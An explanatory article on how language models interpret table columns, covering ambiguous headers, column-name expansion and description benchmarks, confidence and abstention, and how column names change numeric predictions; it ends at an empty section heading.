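# How language models interpret the columns of a table, and when their interpretations are unsupported

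## What does it mean for a language model to interpret a column?

A table holds one record per row and one property per column. In a hospital's table, each row might represent a patient, and the columns might give age, ward and a laboratory result. The column name is the label at the top of a column, such as "age" or "A11". Interpreting a column means stating what quantity its values record, whom they describe, and what unit and codes they use. Anyone who takes over someone else's data has to do this first, traditionally by reading the documentation or calling whoever collected the data.

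Large language models now do some of this work. During pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous body of text, and it acquires broad knowledge of medicine, finance, engineering and most other subjects that produce tables. This domain knowledge includes what hospitals usually measure, but not normally what a clerk at one hospital decided to type under a two-letter heading.

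### How a table reaches a model

A language model takes in a sequence of text, so a two-dimensional table must first be converted into text. The usual method, serialisation, writes out each row as column names followed by values. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) gives the plain form "Feature A: 1.2, Feature B: 3.4". An early system, *TabLLM* (2022), compared nine formats of varying complexity, several of them close to ordinary prose. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) adds two other options, web markup and Python code that would rebuild the table. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026), reviewing this line of work, reports that a model's performance shifts with the format. Name-value pairs put each value beside its name, while web markup and code usually give each name only once,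 at the head of the table or of a list of values, so the model has to connect the two.

Chat assistants often open the file with code instead. According to UCCS's *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a university guide, ChatGPT reads the first several rows to learn the column names and data types, then writes and runs Python to answer the user's question. This code can average a column correctly even if nobody has established what the column represents. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* asks users for "plain-language column names" and warns that the assistant may not analyse all of a large or badly structured file. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, a test of models that work on files with code, point out that a result can look numerically plausible even when it rests on a missing column or an ambiguous header.

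### One column, several meanings

Suppose a hospital sends this extract, which is an invention, without any documentation.

| patient_id | age | ward | stay_days | PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 34 | surgery | 12 | 10.6 |
| 102 | 71 | cardiology | 11 | 12.1 |
| 103 | 58 | orthopaedics | 16 | 9.8 |
| 104 | 45 | surgery | 14 | 11.5 |

It is hard to tell what a column contains from the header "pt" alone. *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Grossman Liu et al., 2021) reports 104,057 medical abbreviations with 170,426 senses. In the clinical notes studied in *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*, "pt" occurred 137 times and meant "patient" in 89% of cases and "physical therapy" in 4%. But "patient", the most common meaning in those notes, makes no sense as the header for a column of decimals.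 In a personnel file, "pt" might well mark part-time status.

The values rule out combinations of a meaning and a way of recording it. Part-time status is a yes-or-no property that a clerk would enter as Y or N, or 1 or 0, so four different decimals exclude it. Physical therapy can be recorded in several ways. *The association between state direct access laws and earlier use*, a study of Medicare patients, has the yes-or-no variables "PT first" and "early PT". The decimals exclude physical therapy in that form, and also as a count of sessions. They do not exclude hours of physical therapy over the whole stay, since 10.6 hours in 12 days is believable.

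The remaining candidate is prothrombin time, a blood test that measures how long plasma takes to clot. UF Health's *Prothrombin Time (PT)* gives a normal range of 11 to 13.5 seconds and adds that laboratories differ. Lower values are fairly common. *The laboratory parameters in predicting the severity and death of COVID-19 patients* cites a Chinese study in which patients outside intensive care had a median of 10.7 seconds, with the middle half between 9.8 and 12.1, the same range as the invented column. The column fits prothrombin time well only if the unit is seconds. Laboratories also express the result as an international normalised ratio (INR), but UF Health gives 0.8 to 1.1 as normal, so the four values cannot be normal INRs. *Prevalence of chronic chikungunya and associated risks factors*, a study in Martinique, recorded prothrombin time in percent, with averages of about 94, so four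 percentages near 10 would be extraordinary. Prothrombin time in seconds is the best reading of the column, though hours of therapy is still possible.

Other evidence could decide between them. A neighbouring column headed "INR" would favour the clotting test, and one headed "OT", for occupational therapy, would favour the other reading. Metadata would be better still. This is text about a table that is not in its cells, such as column descriptions, units, codes, source and purpose. The most useful metadata is usually the data dictionary, a document that states what each column records and the units and codes it uses. Even a table's title helps. *Columbo* (2025), a system that expands abbreviated column names, became more accurate, sometimes significantly, when it could use table names and other context.

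In *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance*, Wretblad, Holmström and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade 798 database columns by how much information a correct description requires. The names and structure of the database were enough for 47% of the columns, such as "birth_date". Another 23% also required a look at the data, and 27% stayed uncertain even with the data. For example, "rank" in a table of Formula 1 results could mean race position or qualifying position, but it actually ranks each driver's fastest lap. The last 2% were columns like "A11" in a table of Czech districts, which nobody could describe without documentation or special knowledge. "PT" is like "rank" because the table narrows down its possible meanings but doesn't settle which one is correct.

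### Four kinds of claim

Imagine that a model, given only the extract, produces four statements about it.

An interpretation is contradicted if the table or its documentation shows that it is false. For example, the interpretation "PT shows whether the patient works part-time (1) or not (0)" is contradicted because the PT column contains no 1s or 0s.

"PT is the hospital's Priority Triage score, on a scale from 0 to 15" is an invented meaning, a definition that neither the metadata nor the values support. All four values lie between 0 and 15, but they would fit countless other scales too, and nothing except the sentence itself suggests that this one exists. The values can support the clotting reading because the test's usual range was already established. Prothrombin time in seconds would have been a poor fit for values near 94 or 0.9.

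A language model might write, "Patient 103 has the lowest PT because of a vitamin K supplement." If PT is the clotting test, this explanation is medically sensible, since a lack of vitamin K slows clotting. It may be true, but the table has no column for medicines or diet. The explanation is therefore an unsupported interpretation, meaning a claim about what values mean or why they occur that the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

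If a model states that the column PT is prothrombin time in seconds when the evidence justifies only "probably", the statement is overconfident, even if the data dictionary later confirms it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) isolates the same fault with a puzzle. A pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it is not in the white one. It might be in the blue box, but a model that answers that it "is" there is overconfident, wherever the pencil turns out to be. On 300 undecidable puzzles like this, Qwen3-4B expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. These rates are weak evidence about larger systems, because they come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

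The everyday word for such errors, "hallucination", blurs these differences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which includes the part-time claim but excludes the true one about prothrombin. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes an older distinction between output that contradicts its source and output that can't be verified from it. The paper's own scheme classifies claims as true, false or unknown, and distinguishes "X is true" from "X is likely true". Both refinements matter for tables because the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes much of what a model asserts about a column.

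Sorting claims this way is difficult. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had one model label 100 biographical claims made by another as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. It labeled 20 as contradicted, but when the researchers checked those by hand, they moved 15 to one of the other two labels.

### Why the four look alike

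All four statements are short, grammatical and confident, and their wording doesn't show how well each is supported. A model writes a description by continuing text, and "PT is" followed by a definition reads equally well with or without evidence. A reader can't tell from the finished sentence which parts came from the cells and which from pretraining. OpenAI argues that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would lead a model to omit the "probably" that the prothrombin claim needed.

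A language model can make text more readable but less accurate. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in plain language. The notes became more readable, but the model changed a remark that a patient felt she was sleeping and did not look at the clock into a statement that she sleeps "but feels like she doesn't". Readers have trouble catching such errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge from an explanation alone whether a model's answer was right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and they trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy. The study used models from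 2023 and 2024, but how people judge explanations has presumably changed less than the models have.

Evidence conflicts on whether asking a model how sure it is helps to identify its wrong answers. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Meyer and colleagues found very good values of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models on 99 trivia questions, though each model made fewer than ten errors. In contrast, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models guessing authors' ages, found that stated confidence was a much better guide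 to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct, and three models were more confident when wrong. Judging an undocumented column is probably closer to guessing ages, because the answer, unlike a trivia fact, may not appear anywhere in the training text.

When the evidence is insufficient, a model can abstain instead of guessing confidently, either by declining to answer or by asking for clarification. For PT, a good abstention would name the two remaining readings and ask for the unit.

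### Three tasks, and how researchers study them

Language models interpret columns in three kinds of task. The simplest is describing the columns, which amounts to drafting the data dictionary that the hospital did not send.

Another is generating features, which are the inputs to a predictive model. A feature can be an original column or a quantity computed from several. If PT means hours of therapy, PT divided by stay_days is a sensible feature, about 0.88 hours a day for patient 101. If PT is a clotting time, the same division gives a meaningless number of seconds per day, but the computer will calculate it either way.

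The third job is explaining anomalies. OpenAI's *Extracting insights with ChatGPT data analysis* lists finding outliers and incorrect data among the assistant's common tasks, and users want to know why a record stands out. Suppose a fifth patient has a PT of 31.0. As a clotting time, this is high but possible, since *Overview of Inflammatory and Coagulation Markers in Elderly Patients with COVID-19* reports values from 9.1 to 100.7 seconds in 493 patients. The cause could be the blood thinner warfarin, liver disease, or a clerk who swapped the digits of 13.0, and the extract doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

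Researchers vary a model's input to find out what it infers from column names and what it infers from numbers. They can add in-context examples, which are rows with their answers, placed in the prompt so that the model can learn from them without retraining. For instance, a researcher might show a model three patients' records with their lengths of stay and ask it to predict a fourth patient's. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied models with 0 to 100 such examples. Without any examples, a model has only its prior, meaning its expectations before it processes the data, and column names evoke most of those expectations.

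Researchers can also anonymise columns by removing the names or replacing them with neutral labels, so that only the values remain informative. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses identifiers such as "feature_001" and leaves the order and format of the row unchanged. The column name "PT" would become "feature_005", and any drop in performance would measure how much the original name had contributed.

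The standard tool in work on explanations is the SHAP value, which estimates how much one feature moved one prediction up or down. Suppose a model predicts an 18% risk of bleeding for patient 102, against an average of 10%. SHAP values of +6 points for PT, +3 for age and −1 for ward would account for the 8-point difference. The +6 shows that the prediction depended on the PT column. It would stay the same if someone renamed the column "feature_005", so any statement about slow clotting has to draw on information other than the SHAP value.

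## How well can models work out what an undocumented column means?

BIRD, a widely used test of whether models can turn an English question into a database query, contains a table of Czech districts. Its first column is district_id, and the other fifteen are named A2 to A16. The extract below shows half of the columns for four districts, with values from Wretblad and colleagues.

| district_id | A2 | A3 | A4 | A10 | A11 | A12 | A13 |
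|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hl.m. Praha | Prague | 1204953 | 100.0 | 12541 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Benesov | central Bohemia | 88884 | 46.7 | 8507 | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| 3 | Beroun | central Bohemia | 75232 | 41.7 | 8980 | 1.9 | 2.21 |
| 4 | Kladno | central Bohemia | 149893 | 67.4 | 9753 | 4.6 | 5.05 |

The names show only the order of the columns, so everything else has to come from the values and general knowledge. Benesov and Kladno are Czech towns, so A2 holds the district and A3 the region. A4 looks like a population to anyone who knows that Prague has more than a million inhabitants, and the reference description confirms it. Yet the people who rated BIRD's columns for difficulty put A4 in the hardest class because it contains only numbers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Prague, so they may well do better than the raters expected.

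The values in A12 and A13 show only part of what the columns mean. A13 is slightly higher than A12 in every row, and the districts rank in the same order on both, so they probably hold the same rate measured twice, perhaps in successive years. Unemployment would fit, but so would the share of households behind on their rent, and nothing in the table favours either.

Answers about column A11 are hard to grade because the reference description may be wrong. Wretblad and colleagues list "Numeric code for the district" as the correct description. But the table already has an identifier that runs 1, 2, 3, and A11's values, which range from 8,507 to 12,541 and are highest in the capital, would fit an average wage at least as well. A grader working from the reference would have to mark "average wage" as wrong even if the column does record wages.

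Few columns are this obscure, though the boundaries between the difficulty classes are imprecise. The paper reports the raters' agreement as a kappa of 0.61 in the text but 0.31 in an appendix, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

### Expanding abbreviated names

Many column names are abbreviations, less clear than "birth_date" but clearer than "A11". Expanding them is the simpler of the two tasks on which researchers have tested models. *NameGuess* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this task, using an unfinished sentence as the prompt. The prompt first gives Customer Name, Product Code and Date as the expansions of c_name, pCd and dt. It then lists up to ten new names from one table and ends with "stand for", so that the model supplies their expansions. A second version puts ten sampled rows before the sentence.

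An expansion counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. On 9,218 columns from the open data of San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles, GPT-4, then the strongest model tested, matched 69.3% from the names alone and 73.4% from the names and rows together. Accuracy fell to 54.7% on the tenth of the names whose spelling was furthest from the full form. Six people who also saw sampled values matched only 43.4% on a subset of 1,200 columns.

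The human figure is low partly because exact match counts harmless differences in wording as errors, such as "photo credit" where the reference has "picture credit". *Columbo* reports that accepting synonyms raised scores for the same method by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

*Columbo*, the 2025 system, uses GPT-4o and works only from table and column names, because privacy rules often prevent access to the cells. GPT-4o first processes the names in batches of 30 tables, sorts the tables into groups and summarises each group and table. It then expands the column names, ten at a time. The prompt for this step contains the table's name, summaries of related tables, nine rules and several worked examples that split a name into pieces, expand each piece and join the results. Finally, the system collects the pieces that GPT-4o has expanded in more than one way, such as dt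 as both "date" and "data", and asks it whether one expansion should apply everywhere.

The table below gives the percentage of exact matches, counting synonyms as matches. GPT-4o produced all the answers. The middle version of *Columbo* keeps the rules and worked examples but is given only column names and omits the final check.

| Dataset | Columns scored | *NameGuess* prompt | *Columbo*, column names only | *Columbo*, full |
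|---|---|---|---|---|
| City open data | 8,881 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance company | 443 | 73.8 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| University | 1,561 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 92.2 |
| AdventureWorks | 824 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 93.3 |
| Environmental science | 3,481 | 65.3 | 87.1 | 90.7 |

The simple prompt does best on the city data, which come from the 2023 benchmark, and the elaborate method gains least there. The simple prompt probably does well because transport and education are common topics online, while a finance company's internal records are not. The elaborate method gains less because someone made up the abbreviations for the test, such as "r" for "area" and "mmj" for "medical". A model learns from pretraining how database designers usually shorten words, which doesn't help with abbreviations that no designer would choose. A benchmark of this kind therefore overstates how well a weak method works and understates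 what a better one can do.

The two papers disagree about how the abbreviations in the test were made. According to *Columbo*, random rules created them by dropping, shuffling and replacing characters. Zhang, Shen and colleagues write that they used such rules for their training data, and that annotators wrote the abbreviations in the test.

Microsoft publishes the AdventureWorks sample database with full column names, which participants in another project later shortened. In one output printed in the paper, GPT-4o recognises it as "a well-known sample database from Microsoft", so some of the 93.3% on AdventureWorks may be recall. The finance and university tables are proprietary, so their 87.6% and 92.2% are better evidence of what a model can work out.

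These percentages also leave out the columns that nobody could expand. Zhang, Shen and colleagues discarded names that remained unclear after annotators read the metadata and the values. In the environmental data, 349 of the 3,830 columns had no reference expansion. One is "airtemp_hmp1_max", and "hmp" appears nowhere in the project's documentation. The model expanded these columns too, but nobody scored the results.

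Even a correctly expanded column name can leave out part of the column's meaning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues give the example of a column headed "glucose" that holds fasting glucose. The name is already a full word, so a model has nothing to expand, but the missing word "fasting" changes how a doctor would read every value.

### What the rest of the table adds

Surrounding information helps much more on some datasets than on others. On the university data, *Columbo* expanded 69.3% of column names correctly when given only the names, and 92.2% when it also used table names, related tables and the final check. Removing only the information about other tables and groups lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 76.6%. The same removal hardly changed accuracy on the environmental data and raised it by a point on the finance data.

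The paper illustrates the effect with a column called RUSS_CD in a table named RUSSELL_INDEX. Russell is a family of American share indexes, so the correct expansion is "Russell Code". *Columbo* requires an expansion to contain the letters of the abbreviation in order, and "Russian Code" also meets that requirement. "Russian" is the more common word, and "Russian Code" sounds plausible as a database column, perhaps holding a code for a country or a language.

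The researchers present this as a possible mistake, not one they recorded. It is realistic because "Russian Code" breaks no rule when judged by the column name alone. The instructions also prevent the model from expressing doubt, since they require one expansion for each piece "even if you are uncertain" and forbid any note that a name is ambiguous. Anyone who later saw "Russian Code" in a list of column names would have no reason to question it.

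Some abbreviations have two valid meanings. In the environmental data, "cond" stood for "condition" in ten columns and "conductance" in twelve. GPT-4o examined an example of each, "reprod_cond" in a table of trapped animals and "canopy cond max" in a table about plants, and correctly concluded that the meaning depends on the table.

Neighbouring columns can help a model interpret an abbreviated column name more than cell values do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023. When the model expanded one name at a time and saw one row of the table, its answers matched the expected ones 45.7% of the time. Nine more rows raised this to 49.0%. Expanding ten names together, still with one row, raised it to 56.0%, and adding rows then barely helped. A name like "SAL" is easier to interpret beside "COMM" and "E_NAME" than above a list of numbers. Cell values can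 still resolve an ambiguous name. "E_NAME" could mean the employee's name or the employer's, and a column full of company names shows that it means the employer's.

Context from the database does little to help when a name's meaning depends on information outside it. *Columbo* also tested GPT-4o on expanding table names. GPT-4o's accuracy was 91.3% for the finance company and 98.3% for the university, but 61.7% for the environmental data, and supplying the correct full column names hardly helped. One of the environmental tables is named "2006_JD_SnowShrub", where "JD" refers to the person who uploaded it.

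### Writing full descriptions

A description of a column must include more than an expansion of its name, and it can be written even when the name isn't an abbreviation. In 2024, Wretblad and colleagues gave six models the structure of a BIRD database, some example rows and up to ten distinct values from the column to be described. They told the models to state the column's main purpose, include only confirmed details and avoid speculation. If a model didn't have enough information, it was to return a fixed sentence saying so.

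Two people then compared each description with a reference and gave it 4 points if it was perfect, 3 if it was correct but padded, 2 if something was missing and 1 if anything in it was wrong. The scores measure whether the descriptions are true, provided the references are true. Many of the references were GPT-4o drafts that people had corrected, which favours GPT-4o in the results. The annotators knew databases well but were not specialists in subjects such as thrombosis, which one database covers.

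GPT-4o's descriptions were perfect for 75% of the columns and wrong for 4%. Cohere's Command R+ was perfect for 63% and wrong for 16%, and the small Mistral 7B was wrong for 22%.

| What a correct description requires | Columns | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Qwen2 72B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and structure | 377 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Names and data | 185 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.84 |
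| Uncertain even with data | 218 | 3.46 | 2.46 | 2.76 | 2.04 |
| Documentation or special knowledge | 17 | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.12 |

Qwen2's scores are low even for easy columns because it padded most of its descriptions. Scores drop in the last row, where Mistral 7B averaged 1.12. The lowest possible grade is 1, so nearly every description it wrote for those 17 columns was wrong. This is a small sample, and 13 of the 17 columns come from the database that contains the district table.

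All six models were allowed to abstain, but only GPT-4o did. It declined to describe 54 columns, of which 3 were among the 17 that required documentation, 26 were among the 218 uncertain ones, and 25 had meanings the raters considered clear. GPT-4o therefore described about seven in eight of the columns where the evidence was insufficient.

In another part of the study, annotators judged only 40% of BIRD's original, human-written descriptions perfect. After GPT-4o rewrote them with access to the originals, 71% were perfect and outright errors almost vanished. The share of columns without a description fell from 18% to 3%, but the share whose descriptions annotators could not judge rose from under 1% to 7%. GPT-4o had probably filled some of the gaps with plausible statements that the annotators could not confirm.

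### When a description only has to be useful

Hand-grading hundreds of descriptions is slow, so many researchers instead measure whether the descriptions help a program do its job. Wretblad and colleagues did both, and the two measures gave different results. GPT-4o wrote a correct database query for 30.1% of BIRD's 1,534 questions without descriptions, 33.3% with the corrected reference descriptions, and 36.8% with Qwen2's descriptions. The annotators had found about 8% of Qwen2's descriptions to be wrong and most of the rest padded, so the extra detail evidently helped more than the errors hurt. Such a gain is good evidence that a set of descriptions is useful, but it can't show that any particular description is true.

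Search is the other common test. *AutoDDG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes whole datasets so that people can find them. Ordinary software first scans every row and records each column's type, range and number of distinct values. A language model then gets each column's name and some sample values, and fills in a form stating whether the column concerns time or place, what kind of thing it records, and how people might use it. For example, it classified a column called "Liabilities" as a monetary value from finance. The model also sums up the dataset's topic in two or three words. From all this it writes a readable description, then a longer one for search engines with as many related terms as possible.

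The researchers used two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how high the relevant datasets ranked in search results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, GPT-4o-mini's search descriptions scored 0.85 for the top ten results on one benchmark, compared with 0.66 for the publishers' original descriptions. On a second benchmark, the gain was only from 0.58 to 0.61, and the readable version scored lower than the originals.

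Zhang, Liu and colleagues also had two larger models judge how faithful each description was to the data. GPT-4o gave the originals 0.34 out of 1 and the readable descriptions by GPT-4o-mini 0.99. These scores are not a fair comparison with human authors, because the judges saw only a sample of the data and the column profiles, without a data dictionary. If a publisher had stated where some wind speeds were measured, and the table had no column for location, the judge would count that detail as unfaithful even if it were true. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that publishers supply such facts themselves. A model also wrote part of the column profiles, so if it misread a column, a description that repeated the mistake would count as faithful.

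Checking descriptions against the data catches some human errors. For example, New York City's "2022 Yellow Taxi Trip Data" contains trips from several years, which a program can detect by computing the range of dates over all the rows. But there is reason to doubt models' judgment of descriptions in general. When Wretblad and colleagues had GPT-4o grade column descriptions, it agreed with the human graders only slightly better than chance, with kappas between 0.12 and 0.25.

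The most recent of these systems, *TACO* (Cai, Menon and colleagues, 2026), builds on *Columbo* and also uses only names. It addresses inconsistent readings of abbreviations within a table. A model may read "wt" as "witness" in "wt_species_code" but as "weight" in "wt_stake", for example, although the abbreviation should have the same meaning in both. *TACO* therefore expands all names first, giving each abbreviation the same meaning across the dataset where possible. GPT-4o then writes a one-sentence description of each column, with synonyms, keywords and questions that a user might ask. Finally, GPT-4o generates three questions for each column, and a search program compares them with all the descriptions. If the intended column doesn't rank first, GPT-4o receives the competing descriptions and rewrites that column's description to distinguish it from them. The system keeps the new description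 only if it is closer to the questions than the old one.

The measure is the share of questions for which the search returns the right column first or among the first few results. On one public dataset of 157 columns, the right column came first for 7% of questions with the bare names, 15% with descriptions from the prompt of Wretblad and colleagues, and 53% with *TACO*. On the largest collection, with 90,477 columns, the figure for *TACO* was 11%.

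These figures partly reflect whether the descriptions are correct, because for the public data the researchers derived the test questions from the correct expansions. A description of "wt" as "witness" would rarely match a question about weight. But the rewriting step isn't tied to the correct expansions. GPT-4o writes both the practice questions and the description, so if it has misread the column, it may misread it the same way both times, and the rewriting would then make a wrong description more distinctive.

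Cai and colleagues repeated the test with full names in place of the abbreviations. On the dataset of 157 columns, the simple prompt put the right column first for 70% of questions, up from 15%, and *TACO* reached 82%. Clear names helped more than the three-step procedure did. Wretblad and colleagues replaced every name in BIRD with labels like "A11". Models then wrote far fewer correct queries, and supplying the reference descriptions raised their accuracy by more than 20%.

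All of these tests assume that each column has a unique name, but real files can have missing or duplicate headers. The tests also used old models. Even the 2026 study relied mainly on GPT-4o, released in 2024. Current models would very likely score higher where the names and values contain enough clues, but for a column like A11, even a stronger model can only recognise the dataset or guess.

### Matching columns to a fixed glossary

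Many companies keep a business glossary, a fixed list of agreed terms and definitions. A model that matches columns to glossary entries chooses each meaning instead of composing it. *Column Vocabulary Association (CVA)* (Martorana, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of matching in a public competition, using general vocabularies in place of a company's glossary. Round 1 had 141 columns to match against 2,881 properties from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Round 2 had 1,181 columns and 1,192 custom terms.

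The model received the column's name, the table's name and the other column names, but no values. It could search the vocabulary with a tool, and it returned up to five entries in order of relevance. The score was the share of columns for which the correct entry was among those entries. Before the organisers scored the full set, participants could check their methods on a sample with known answers, which had 9 columns in round 1 and 11 in round 2.

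In round 2, GPT-4o found the right entry for all 11 sample columns and for 52% of the full set. In round 1, the setting that did best on the sample scored 89% there and about 50% on all 141 columns, while a different setting reached 70% on all 141. The paper's summary puts the 100% from round 2 beside the 70% from round 1, which makes the drop in round 2 look much smaller than it was.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in round 2. If GPT-4o's true success rate were 52% and the sample were typical, it would get all 11 right only about once in 1,300 attempts. More likely, the sample was easier than the rest or the full run was harder. In the full run, the researchers split the vocabulary and the columns into 75 files each and gave the model one file of columns at a time. They had also chosen the model and settings that did best on the sample, which tends to inflate the sample score.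 A perfect result on a dozen columns is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a thousand more.

SentenceBERT, an older technique that compares the wording of a column with the wording of each vocabulary entry, did better on one measure. In round 2, it placed the right entry among its top five for 68% of the columns, though it ranked that entry first for only 37%, against 49% for GPT-4o. Martorana and colleagues suspect that the same institution wrote both the column names and the vocabulary, in which case their wording would already agree and broad knowledge of the world would add little.

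A fixed list of terms prevents a model from making up its own only if the model obeys the list, and it causes a problem when the right term is missing. In earlier work by the same group, models labelled columns about mental health "Mental Health", although that term was not in the vocabulary. This broke the instructions, but the label was probably more accurate than the nearest permitted term.

Expanding abbreviated column names before matching them to concepts seems to help. The Environmental Data Initiative, an online repository, wanted to link 36,000 columns to about 2,000 scientific concepts. Standard matching methods were right less than 30% of the time on a labelled set. After *Columbo* expanded the names, a matching program reached 83%. Staff still confirm or correct each link.

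### Confidence in wrong answers

None of these six studies reports how confident a model was in its wrong descriptions compared with its right ones, so they give no AUROC for this task. The two indirect signs are GPT-4o's abstentions on BIRD and the ratings Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o give each expanded name, from 0 (almost certainly wrong) to 5 (almost certainly right).

The researchers used the model's ratings of its own confidence to decide which names a person should check. A person corrected the 10% of columns with the lowest ratings in one version of the experiment and a random 10% in another. Searches improved by about the same amount in both. The researchers measured only search results and did not count wrong expansions, so low ratings may still have identified more errors than random selection would.

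## How does a column's name change what a model concludes from the numbers?

A column name can change a model's answer even when nobody asks what the column means. Suppose an engineer gives a model the dimensions and failure loads of five concrete beams and asks it to predict the failure load of a sixth. The model can look for a pattern in the numbers. If the headings include "depth" and "steel ratio", it can also use what it learned in pretraining about how beams fail. In a study from November 2026, Ma and colleagues measured what the numbers and the pretraining knowledge each contribute.

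### What names add when rows are few

The study covers five models, most of which now have newer successors. Three are proprietary (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5), and two have downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). The 20 datasets come from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry, dental anatomy and urban transport. They are small, with 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 features, and six of them appeared after the models were trained, to guard against memorised answers. In each trial, the prompt gave the model some rows with their answers, then one row without its answer, and the model had to return a single number. It could not reason step by step or use tools. The anonymised prompt kept the numbers and their order, but left out the feature names and called the quantity to predict only a "target value".

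The table gives median R² across the datasets. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average answer. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. If the squared errors add up to 100 for guessing the average and 60 for the model, R² is 0.4. The last row of the table pools the results of three standard machine-learning programs trained on the same rows of data.

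| Rows with answers | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anonymised columns | −13.422 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Language models, correct names | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Standard programs | – | −0.081 | 0.227 | 0.605 | 0.777 | 0.846 |

Given column names but no example rows, the models did worse than guessing the average. Wrong scale was only part of the problem, since even the best possible rescaling would have raised their R² to just 0.11 or so. With names and five rows, they reached an R² of 0.346, 0.343 higher than with the rows alone. Names raised R² in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. By 100 rows, the gain from names had shrunk to 0.04, because the numbers then contained most of the information the names had supplied.

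The gain depends on the model already knowing something about what the names refer to. Ma and colleagues also tested CARTE, a much smaller program that takes column names as input, and names hardly helped it at any number of rows. The language models gained least on a dataset about the solubility of drugs in polymers, whose 30 features are molecular descriptors with names that convey little. The number of columns may also have limited the gain there. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a model that could find and copy one column among as many as 60 but failed to combine 30 of them. Most of the tables in Ma and colleagues' study have far fewer columns, so the gain of 0.343 may not carry over to a table with a hundred.

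### Names have to fit their columns

Any sensible-looking names might help by making the task look more like ordinary text. To check this, the researchers changed the match between names and numbers in three ways and repeated the test with five rows.

| Version of the table | Gain in R² over anonymised columns |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Names shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
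| Names from another domain | −0.063 |

Rescaling multiplied each column by its own secret factor, either a number between 5 and 31.6 or the reciprocal of one. In a hospital table, every age might be eight times too large, so that a patient of 34 appears as 272. Knowledge of patients' usual ages then no longer helps a model interpret the column, but knowledge that older patients tend to stay longer still does. About two thirds of the gain remained after rescaling. So names supply some information about typical sizes and more about how one quantity depends on another.

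Shuffling moved each feature name to the wrong column, as if "age" stood above the clotting times. Almost all of the gain disappeared, and what was left came from the name of the target, which was still correct. Compared with a prompt that gave only the target's name, the shuffled names added about 0.01, too little to distinguish from zero. Names from another domain did not help. When the researchers compared the two versions trial by trial, the difference was −0.010, again indistinguishable from zero, although the figure of −0.063 looks like slight harm. Misleading names could have pushed R² far down, since it has no lower limit, but on these datasets they mostly just failed to help.

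The researchers measured each gain against anonymised columns. This comparison matters because, as *Beyond Correctness* points out, a performance gap between true and altered names doesn't by itself show that the true names improve prediction.

Nearly all of the gain from naming the columns came from the feature names, which raised R² by 0.334 on their own. Naming the target as well added only 0.009. The models used the names without being told to. Asking them to treat the names as informative added 0.014, and asking them to consider cause and effect added less than 0.001. Someone who wants a model to judge the numbers alone therefore has to remove the column names, and may also have to replace words in the values. Nine of the datasets contained such words, including "male" and "female". When the researchers replaced these words with codes and then restored them, R² rose by a further 0.214.

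In a separate run, the models wrote out their reasoning. Given column names, they introduced terms that appeared nowhere in the prompt, such as "incisors" and "molars" for a table of tooth measurements. Without names, they wrote about "numerical" and "categorical" features. As the researchers added names step by step, the number of specialist terms per answer rose from about 1 to 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.6 to 17 for Qwen3.5, and accuracy rose too. But with names present, writing out the reasoning improved R² in only 49 of 100 combinations, about what chance would give, so the models evidently did not need to write the knowledge down to use it.

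### Two inputs that only their names distinguish

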